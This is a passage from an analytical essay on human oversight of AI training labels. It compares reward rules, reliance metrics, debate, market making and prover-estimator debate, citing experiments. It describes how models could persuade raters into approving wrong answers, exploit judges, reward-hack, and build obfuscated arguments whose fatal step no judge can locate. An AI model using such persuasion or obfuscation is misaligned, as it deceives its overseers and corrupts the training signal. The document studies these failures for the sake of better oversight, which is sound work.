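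Fogliato and colleagues measured another possible drawback of recording a first judgement. When radiologists marked a finding that the AI hadn't flagged, those who had seen its output from the start wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who had recorded their own judgement first. For the most serious findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. The numbers are small and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, but the group that judged first may have taken disagreement less seriously as a warning. Labelling software can compensate for this by sending every disagreement, along with a random sample of agreements, to a second rater who hasn't seen the argument.

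The opposite worry is that raters will take less care with the first judgement if they know help is coming. They may not spend ten minutes searching a story for the decisive passage if the model is about to quote one. A careless first label would be a poor blind label, and it would also give the rater little to weigh the model's argument against. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava guarded against this by not telling annotators that there would be a second pass. That works the first time, but people who do such work every week will soon expect a second pass.

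None of the studies here measured whether expecting AI help makes raters less careful in their first judgement. The radiologists who committed first often spent only a short time on the AI's output, so they seem to have done most of their work before they saw it. But no group worked without AI, so we can't tell whether they would have looked harder if they had expected no help. A developer could test this cheaply by telling half the raters that the model's argument will follow and the other half that it won't, then comparing both groups' first labels with gold labels. If expecting help makes raters careless, the developer could pay for accuracy on the first label, or withhold the argument on a random share of items so that raters can't count on seeing it.

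## Which of the two labels should be used

Commit-then-reveal gives a developer two labels for every item, and the developer still has to choose which one to reward in training. If the reward comes from the revised label, the model still gains by persuading the rater, much as it would if she had read its argument first. Having recorded an answer may make her harder to persuade, but the experiments on committing first don't establish how much.

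### What an argument does to 1,000 labels

Suppose a model answers 1,000 two-option questions and gets half of them right. Before reading the model's arguments, a rater labels 700 correctly, and she is equally accurate whether the model is right or wrong. She then reads the model's argument on each question and may change her label. These invented numbers match the approval rates used earlier for the three raters.

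When the model's arguments are strong, we can assume that a labeler who can't check them changes her label only towards the model's answer, and that one who can check them never gives up a correct label.

| | Model right (500 items) | Model wrong (500 items) | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labels correct | 350 | 350 | 700 |
| Uncheckable argument: labels corrected | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Uncheckable argument: labels corrupted | 0 | 200 | 200 |
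| Uncheckable argument: revised labels correct | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Checkable argument: labels corrected | 125 | 50 | 175 |
| Checkable argument: labels corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checkable argument: revised labels correct | 475 | 400 | 875 |

In the 50 corrections where the model is wrong, the rater had initially made the same mistake as the model. She changed her mind after reading the model's argument and finding the error in it.

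### What five rules would pay for

The next table shows the average score an answer gets under each rule, where an approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0. The change is the revised label minus the first, so it is negative when the rater switches from approval to rejection.

| What the model is paid for | Uncheckable: right answer | Uncheckable: wrong answer | Checkable: right answer | Checkable: wrong answer |
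|---|---|---|---|---|
| First label, with or without a record of the change | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Revised label | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Size of the change | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| Label on items where both labels agree | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.22 |

If the developer uses only the first label, the model's arguments can't affect it because the rater hasn't read them. When the arguments are checkable, she loses the 175 corrections they would have led to. When they aren't, she loses 100 corrections but avoids 200 new mistakes.

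This rule still rewards answers that look right to someone without help. Suppose the 30% approval for wrong answers is an average, where half of them look plausible and get 60% approval and the other half get none. Training soon removes the implausible ones. The remaining wrong answers then get 60% approval, not far below the 70% for right answers, even though no rater has read the model's arguments. This training also doesn't reward the model for explaining its answers well.

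Rewarding the model based on the revised label is better than using the first label if raters can check the model's arguments, and worse if they can't. When they can't, a right answer gets only 0.20 more reward than a wrong one, half the difference under the first label. The reward also doesn't depend on the first label, so it is the same whether the rater approved of the answer from the start or only after reading the argument. A pilot study can't permanently settle whether raters can check the arguments, because training on these labels changes the arguments.

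Rewarding the model for how much the rater's label changes is appealing because it seems to reward only what the argument contributed. Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar* proposes a similar way to get the truth from an unreliable informant, which is to pay them whenever their information changes your mind. Grace notes that you could avoid paying by denying that you had changed your mind. She suggests tying your belief to an action or a bet, so that you lose something by hiding the change. Raters don't pay the model with their own money, but if a rater clings to her first answer, a sound argument still earns no reward.

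This rule favours right answers when the arguments are checkable, but when they aren't, it rewards wrong answers twice as much as right ones. Arguments for wrong answers change 200 of the 350 labels that first went against the model (57%), while arguments for right answers are more convincing and change 100 of 150 (67%). But the rater already approves most right answers, so there are fewer labels left to change. With these first labels, arguments for right answers would have to be more than 2.3 times as convincing as those for wrong answers to get more reward. Under the reweighting used earlier, with right and wrong answers equally common at the start, five rounds would cut the share of right answers from 50% to 3%. The rule ignores the rater's final level of approval, and a model can exploit that by choosing answers she would reject on her own.

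Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) also rewards changes of mind, but the reward goes to a separate model. As *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) describes the scheme, one model predicts what a person will answer after reading a series of arguments, and an adversary writes arguments meant to change that prediction. At the end, the person reads all the arguments and gives an answer, which is used to train the predictor. The developer then discards the adversary and uses the predictor to answer questions.

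The predictor is rewarded for anticipating the person's final answer, so it gains nothing from choosing an answer that people would at first reject. The adversary also has little reason to mislead if a later argument can undo the effect and the predictor has learned to expect that. But the final answer is still an exposed label, so if some false argument remains more convincing than every correction, the predictor will learn to give the false answer. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) implements full cycles of market making with language models. It lists protecting the predictor against false claims and designing rewards that prevent gaming among the remaining problems.

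A rule that looks more cautious is to keep only the items on which the rater's two labels agree. With uncheckable arguments, that leaves 700 items, of which she labelled 500 (71%) correctly. The developer discards 300 items and gains about one percentage point of accuracy over the first labels. With checkable arguments, 825 items remain and 85% of their labels are correct, slightly less than if the developer used all the revised labels.

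Both labels come from the same person, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Keeping only the items where they agree also lets the model benefit from persuasion, because an argument that turns a rejection into an approval removes the item from the data. In the uncheckable case, this removes 200 initially rejected wrong answers and raises the approval rate for the remaining wrong answers from 30% to 50%.

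A developer can close that gap by rewarding an answer only if the rater approves it both before and after reading the model's argument. Right answers then earn 0.70 whether or not the arguments can be checked, while wrong ones earn 0.30 with uncheckable arguments and 0.20 with checkable ones. On these numbers the rule is never worse than using the first label alone. But it withholds the reward from up to 125 right answers that the rater accepted only after reading a sound argument. It also gives the model a reason to write as little as possible, since under this rule an argument can only reduce the chance of a reward.

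The fifth rule rewards the model based on the first label and uses the change in labels only to measure influence. The model has the same incentives as under the first label alone, including the incentive to look right, and the revised labels still don't contribute to the reward. The rule requires a second reading, but it shows the developer whether the model's arguments are helping or misleading people. The risk is that somebody later uses this measurement to choose between versions of the model, which would turn it into a reward. Choosing the version that changes the most labels would favour persuasion, while choosing the one that changes the fewest would penalise the 175 corrections along with any corruptions and favour a model that tells raters nothing useful.

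If raters are reasonably accurate without help, the fifth rule seems the best default for training. A finished model's arguments no longer adapt to the raters, so a developer who has shown that raters can check those arguments might well prefer the more accurate revised labels for testing, at least until the developer starts using test results to choose which versions to train further.

The reasoning above uses invented numbers, not results from training one model under each rule. Existing experiments cover parts of it. Wen and colleagues trained on exposed labels, with the flaws described earlier, and Hackenburg and colleagues selected political messages by their predicted effect on opinion, which amounts to rewarding changes in opinion. A direct test would train copies of one model under the five rules, then measure how often each copy is right and how often fresh raters approve its wrong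 answers.

### Counting helpful and harmful switches

To measure influence, a developer needs to know both how many labels changed and whether the changes were improvements. In the example, uncheckable arguments change 300 labels and checkable ones change 175, but these totals don't show whether the labels got better. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on when people follow AI advice, makes the same criticism of measuring only how often people switch. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava mainly measure the effect of their model's reasoning this way, by the share of labels revised.

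Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures that compare each switch with a gold label:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of items on which the person switches to the right answer, out of those where the person was first wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of items on which the person keeps the right answer, out of those where the person was first right and the AI was wrong.

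Both measures therefore need a first label.

For the uncheckable arguments in the example, relative AI reliance is 100 out of 150, or 67%, and relative self-reliance is 150 out of 350, or 43%. For the checkable arguments, the figures are 83% and 100%. Neither measure includes the 50 items on which the rater and the model were both wrong until she found the fault in its argument. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because the person isn't relying on the AI. They matter a good deal for labelling because they show that a rater is checking the argument, so a developer should count them separately. Raees and Papangelis describe another scheme that includes them.

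Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance must add up to more than 100% to show that people follow right advice more readily than wrong advice. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad, and switches at random in 30% of disagreements, will score 30% on the first and 70% on the second. The sum would still be 100% at any other rate of random switching.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person labelled 16 reviews. After labelling each one, they saw an AI system's prediction and could revise their label. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw a very limited form of argument, in which the words that had most influenced the prediction were highlighted in the review.

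| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Sum | 101.5% | 108.3% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People who saw only the AI's verdict switched to it in 29.6% of disagreements where the AI was right and 28.1% of those where it was wrong, which suggests they could hardly tell the difference. Schemmer and colleagues took the other 71.9%, where the AI was wrong and people kept their own answer, as a sign that people could tell when the AI was wrong.

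The highlighted words seem to have helped a little. Relative AI reliance rose by 9 points, which was barely significant, and the effect of the advice on accuracy differed significantly between the two groups. Relative self-reliance fell, but not significantly, and the study was too small to rule out a real loss. We estimate from the reported test that the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5.

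In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice than explanations without examples did. But people who saw examples were also less likely to resist wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. A developer who counted only switches to correct advice would have missed this second effect.

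A single combined score can hide the same problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations improved its measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode 37.7% of wrong advice when they saw explanations and 40.0% when they didn't, and there was no sign that the effect of explanations depended on whether the advice was right. When advice is usually right, following all of it slightly more often raises such a score.

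### Separate panels

Switch counts come from people who recorded an answer before seeing the model's advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis review used this two-step design, at least in part. If answering first makes people discount advice, switch counts will understate how much the model's arguments would influence raters who read them from the start, as ordinary raters usually do.

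A developer can avoid this by giving the same items to two panels, one that labels them without seeing the arguments and one that reads the arguments first. If raters are assigned at random and both panels get the same pay, instructions and source material, a difference in approval between them is the effect of the arguments. Jain and colleagues divided their fact-checkers this way, and no one took part in more than one version during that round.

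Separate panels show only the net effect of the arguments. If approval of wrong answers falls from 30% to 20%, the arguments may have corrected 50 labels in 500 and corrupted none, or corrected 100 and corrupted 50. To see the individual changes as well, a developer can have one panel commit to labels before reading the arguments and revise them afterward, while the other panel reads the arguments from the start. The first panel's initial labels serve as blind labels, provided that expecting help doesn't make those raters careless. Comparing its revised labels with the other panel's labels shows whether committing first protected raters from being misled by the arguments.

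Without gold labels, the panels can show that arguments raise approval, but not whether they raise it for wrong answers. The most important comparison is therefore between the panels' false positive rates, and detecting a small difference takes many labels. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, each panel needs about 1,400 labels on wrong answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35% at the 5% significance level.

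Each panel needs about 2,800 labels if the model is wrong half the time, but about 28,000 from a random sample if it is wrong only 5% of the time. A developer with gold labels can pick out wrong outputs in advance. Raters who see almost nothing but wrong outputs may become unusually suspicious, though, so the set should still include plenty of right ones.

Those figures hold only if every label is independent, but some raters approve more readily than others. If each person labels 20 wrong outputs and the correlation between one person's labels is 0.05, each panel needs roughly twice as many labels on wrong outputs, about 2,700 from 135 raters. The developer also needs many different items, since a few unusually misleading ones could otherwise produce the whole effect.

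In the fact-checking study, each group had about 72 raters, who labelled about 36 sentences each. If they spread their work evenly, each group gave roughly 470 labels on the low-confidence sentences that the assistant had rated wrongly. By the same formula, that is enough to detect a difference of about nine points reliably. The 16-point loss among raters who saw the assistant's full case was clearly detectable, but a five-point loss could easily have been missed.

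## When raters cannot judge without the model's help

On some tasks, raters know so little that their blind labels carry almost no information. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked people two-option questions about stories they could not read. In 91% of the debates, the participants began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. If they had labelled a model's answer at that point, they would have been about as likely to agree with a wrong answer as with a right one (a likelihood ratio of about 1). Raters will be in the same position whenever a model knows much more than they do, and the model may be the only source of the information they need.

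Labels that raters give after reading the model's argument can be informative, but only if wrong answers are harder to defend to those raters than right ones.

Raters who talk to the model are not necessarily persuaded more often by right answers than by wrong ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, which a trial group of students got right only 47% of the time. Other people answered the questions and then discussed five of them with a language model told to defend a particular answer. When participants never learned the correct answers, an assistant that had consistently defended wrong ones persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had consistently defended right ones. Defending the right answer made an assistant more persuasive only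 with people who were already very confident in their own answer, and raters who can't judge without help are rarely that confident.

When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the two assistants persuaded them 21% and 67% of the time. A developer could give raters similar feedback on items with gold labels. But this feedback mainly teaches people which assistant to believe, so if a model is right nine times out of ten, raters will also trust its wrong answers.

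### Arguments from both sides

One proposal, from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), is to give the model an opponent. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and picks a winner, and each model gains only what the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds for a given task.

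In their example, a person asks where to go on holiday. One model suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first model objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person sees only this line of argument rather than a full list of considerations, but it should be enough to settle the matter if both models argue as well as possible.

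Irving and colleagues make the idea more precise by replacing the person with a fast algorithm H that answers yes or no. Three ways of judging a claim q then correspond to three conditions for approving it:

- H(q): the judge approves the claim on her own.
- There is an x such that H(q, x): some argument x passes her check.
- There is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y): some argument x passes her check whatever the opponent replies.

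The first condition corresponds to a blind label and the second to a label from a rater who can check the argument. Complexity theory classifies problems by the computing resources they require, and the second condition covers the class it calls NP. Debates with more turns can cover problems up to a class called PSPACE, which researchers generally believe is much larger.

Counting primes shows how this works. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose a model claims there are 26 and, when asked to split the total, says that 15 are at most 50 and 11 are above 50. The true figures are 15 and 10, so its opponent challenges the count for the upper half. The model has to split that range too, and after at most seven halvings it is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge can then reject the total by checking that 91 is 7 times 13, without counting the primes herself.

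The theory assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge judges the last step reliably. Human raters make mistakes at that step too, and a debater could learn which mistakes they make.

### What happened when people judged debates

The first results with human judges were discouraging. In the experiment by Parrish and colleagues described earlier, the writers who argued for each answer also picked out one to three supporting passages. The 194 judges, who had 90 seconds with the story, did best when they saw the passages without the arguments and worst when they had only the story. A quarter of those who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments. But the writers had not replied to each other, so nobody pointed out the faults in the wrong argument.

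Later experiments let debaters reply to each other. Michael and colleagues had people, most of them student debaters, argue over several rounds before a judge who couldn't read the story. In other sessions, GPT-4 did the arguing. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models to argue about the same kind of story. Both studies also tested ordinary consultancy, in which a single advocate defended the right answer half the time.

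Many raters already have an opinion on the question, unlike judges of fictional stories. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. These participants judged factual claims, for instance about how well cloth masks block aerosols, before and after hearing from GPT-4o. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technical developments. Each person judged only one case, and about half started with a false general belief about the topic.

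| Study | Accuracy without arguments | After a single advocate | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advocates | near 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | near 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% (single advocate), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% (single advocate), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

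Debate did better than a single advocate in every comparison except the one with GPT-4 in 2023, where the difference was not significant. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges who heard it alone were right 87% of the time in those cases, and 74% of the time when it defended the right answer. Human advocates of wrong answers deceived judges 40% of the time. If human advocates defended right and wrong answers equally often, a judge's approval of a lone advocate's answer had a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, compared with about 5 for a verdict after a debate.

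Rahman and colleagues report enough detail to calculate how a lone advocate changed people's labels. Before the conversation, people agreed with the advocate's position in 62% of the sessions where it was right and 39% of those where it was wrong, a ratio of 1.6. Afterwards they agreed in 84% and 63%, and the ratio fell to 1.3. When someone's first judgement was correct and the advocate argued against it, the person kept it in 49% of sessions. Debate raised the ratio from about 1.7 to 2.3, assuming that judges were equally accurate on true and false claims.

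Most of debate's advantage over a single advocate in that study came from people with mainstream views. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single advocate, compared with 8.6% of sessions with a debate. Among sceptics, debate's advantage was about five points, which was not significant.

The result from Carro and colleagues is weaker than it looks. Accuracy in their debate group started at 41%, below chance, so a debate that left everyone guessing would have raised it to 50%. The percentages imply a group of 92, which is too few to distinguish 58% from chance. Better evidence comes from another group, who read a debate before discussing it together. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after the reading and did not improve further after the discussion, although the gain from reading was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests.

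A developer can get more accurate labels by discarding those from unsure judges. Khan and colleagues found that judges who read a debate were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and were right on 94% of those. The same cut-off raised accuracy in Carro and colleagues' pooled debate data only from 61% to 74%. The remaining questions are also likely to be the easier ones, so discarding labels helps least with the questions for which the developer needed debate.

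### More persuasive advocates

A procedure that works with today's advocates could fail once training makes them more persuasive. To study this, Khan and colleagues generated up to 16 versions of each argument and used another model to pick the one most likely to persuade the judge. Judges became less accurate as lone advocates became more persuasive, because the selection strengthened arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones. In debates, judges became more accurate when both sides became more persuasive.

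This is the best evidence so far for the premise of debate, but the judges in that part of the study were language models. The human results from Michael and colleagues point the same way. When skilled people argued instead of GPT-4, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates and fell from 80% to 74% with a lone advocate, though both changes could be due to chance. Choosing the best of 16 arguments is also much milder than training a model over many rounds to win. Khan and colleagues add that their models had already been through RLHF, which tends to make models honest, and that debate might work less well with deceptive ones.

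Researchers have begun to train models to debate. Carro and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters before a weaker model, which improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate training led to less reward hacking (earning reward without doing what the developer wants) than standard training on AI ratings. Results with AI judges may not carry over to people. In Carro and colleagues' own tests, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's score from 85% to 90% but seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4 worse.

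It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the debating itself. In a debate, someone is always looking for evidence for the right answer, while a lone advocate of a wrong answer has every reason to leave that evidence out. In 52% of judges' mistakes with lone human advocates, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from an advocate of the wrong answer. That fits the finding by Parrish and colleagues that passages supporting both answers helped and the arguments added nothing. Showing raters the case for both answers also gave no significant overall benefit in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues or in the first study by Recchia and colleagues. A useful experiment would give one group of raters a full debate and another group only the quotations from it.

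### Arguments a rater can check

If judges rely heavily on quotations, the developer needs to know that the quotations are real. Khan and colleagues used a program to mark the quotations that matched the story, and told judges to trust only those. Without that check, they point out, an advocate of the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was right. Irving and colleagues had made the same point about debate in general. For example, two models can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

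Genuine quotations can still mislead. In the sessions with human advocates, those who argued alone revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in debates. Judges made more mistakes with lone advocates, even though they saw more of the text and all of it was certified as accurate.

The WebGPT paper (2021) describes a language model that browses the web to answer questions and learns from human feedback. In it, Nakano and colleagues warn that such a model may pick sources because people will find them convincing, even if they don't represent the evidence fairly. A rater who opens every link will find that each source supports the answer, and approve it. Parrish and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that question-answering systems often give believable but false answers.

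One accurate quotation can prove that a character in a story mentions a factory, but no number of quotations can prove that nobody does, because an unquoted passage might mention one. If one does, an opponent can refute the claim by quoting it. Claims that something is absent are more common than they seem, since "the evidence supports this answer" implies that there isn't stronger evidence against it.

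Software tests have the same limitation. Suppose a program gives the wrong output for 5% of possible inputs. If the model picks the tests, the program can pass all of them. If the rater draws inputs at random, the program has a 36% chance of passing 20 tests and a 5% chance of passing 60. Passing the random tests is good evidence because the model did not choose them. But random tests may never reach an error that affects one input in a million, even if a malicious user could find it.

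A formal proof avoids this problem because a program can check every step, so the developer may not need a rater for a mathematical claim. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the user asked, but a rater can do that without reading the model's arguments. Few tasks that need human labels allow such proofs. A legal opinion or a research plan may contain parts that a rater can check, such as a citation or a calculation, but its conclusion usually also depends on judgement.

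### Training towards a settled belief

The scheme in Hubinger's *AI safety via market making*, described earlier, also lets the rater read misleading arguments. But it trains a predictor to forecast what she will believe once an adversary has no argument left that would change her mind.

A rater who has not read the story about the Belphins might give "robots" a probability of 0.5. The adversary shows her the quotations about another solar system, and her probability drops to 0.2. If the predictor had forecast 0.2, the adversary could gain by showing her the passage that settles the question, which raises her probability to 0.9. If nothing else the adversary can find moves her much, the predictor does best by forecasting 0.9 from the start, even though the first argument lowered her probability. A model rewarded for the rater's approval after that first argument would have learned to say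 "aliens".

If B(S) is the rater's belief after she has read a set of arguments S, the predictor is looking for a value p such that

B(S) = p and B(S with x added) = p, for every further argument x that the adversary can find

A false belief can also meet this condition if no correction convinces the rater. The right rebuttal may depend on mathematics she doesn't know, or be too long for her to read. She may also have become so attached to a mistaken view that she dismisses sound objections.

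Some raters may never settle on an answer, because a person who tends to agree with whatever she read last will change her mind with each new argument. Her final belief then depends on when the procedure stops. Rahman and colleagues' study suggests that this is a risk. When a lone advocate disagreed with a person's first judgement, it changed the person's mind in 75% of sessions where the advocate was right and 51% where the advocate was wrong. A rater who can be persuaded so easily of both right and wrong answers might give a different answer after one more argument.

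*From Competition to Coordination* presents market making as replacing a contest of persuasion with an equilibrium of incentives. That describes how the two models relate to each other, but the equilibrium still depends on what persuades the judge. We know of no experiment that has tested the full procedure with human raters, so it isn't clear how often their beliefs would settle, or how often the settled belief would be right.

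### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debate and market making both need someone to find the fault in a bad argument. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debates with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems with the rules but couldn't fix one they called the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find.

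The prime-counting debate worked because the opponent could count each half and see which figure was false. Now suppose a model tells a judge who can only do division that a 300-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two primes of about 150 digits each. The opponent can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors and nobody knows a practical way to find them, so the opponent can't give the judge a factor to check.

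The dishonest model argues that the number has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. One of these claims is false, but the opponent can't identify which. It has to guess at this and every further halving, about 500 times. The debate will almost certainly end at a number that doesn't divide the original. The judge will check that final step correctly and approve a false claim.

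The dishonest model doesn't need to know where the factor is either, so it can build such an argument without knowing its weak point. Long arguments about medicine or economics could have the same structure, with hundreds of plausible steps and a conclusion that both debaters know to be wrong for some other reason. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that long arguments are hard to avoid altogether because a calculation that is short for an AI may become impossibly long when broken into steps a person can judge. Debate is meant to avoid this by following a single path through the steps, which helps only if somebody knows which path to follow.

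A judge could protect herself from faulty arguments by rejecting every long one that she can't check in full, but she would also reject sound ones, and the developer would lose the help the arguments were meant to provide. If she can't tell sound long arguments from faulty ones, her approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 however strict she is, so it is no evidence that an argument is sound.

In *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a way to handle arguments that contain an error neither model can locate. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability and doesn't have to identify which is false. The prover can then challenge a probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. In the example, the estimator could give each half of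 the range the same probability of containing the factor. The prover can't show that this is wrong unless it can locate the factor, so it gains nothing from hiding the error from both models.

The guarantee requires that the conclusion not depend on tiny differences between probabilities. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must be true, and errors in the steps are unrelated. If each step has a 99% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 37% chance. If each has a 99.9% chance, the conclusion has a 90% chance. A judge would have to tell 99% from 99.9% at each step, which people are unlikely to manage. The method suits arguments whose conclusions rest on several separate lines of evidence, so that a small error in any one matters little.

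A developer can estimate how serious the problem is for human raters by planting faults in sound arguments of different lengths and counting how often a debate exposes them. If the rate drops sharply beyond 20 steps, approvals of longer arguments deserve little weight. This estimate would probably be too optimistic, because someone who plants a fault knows where it is, and a model's own mistakes may be in places where nobody would think to put one.
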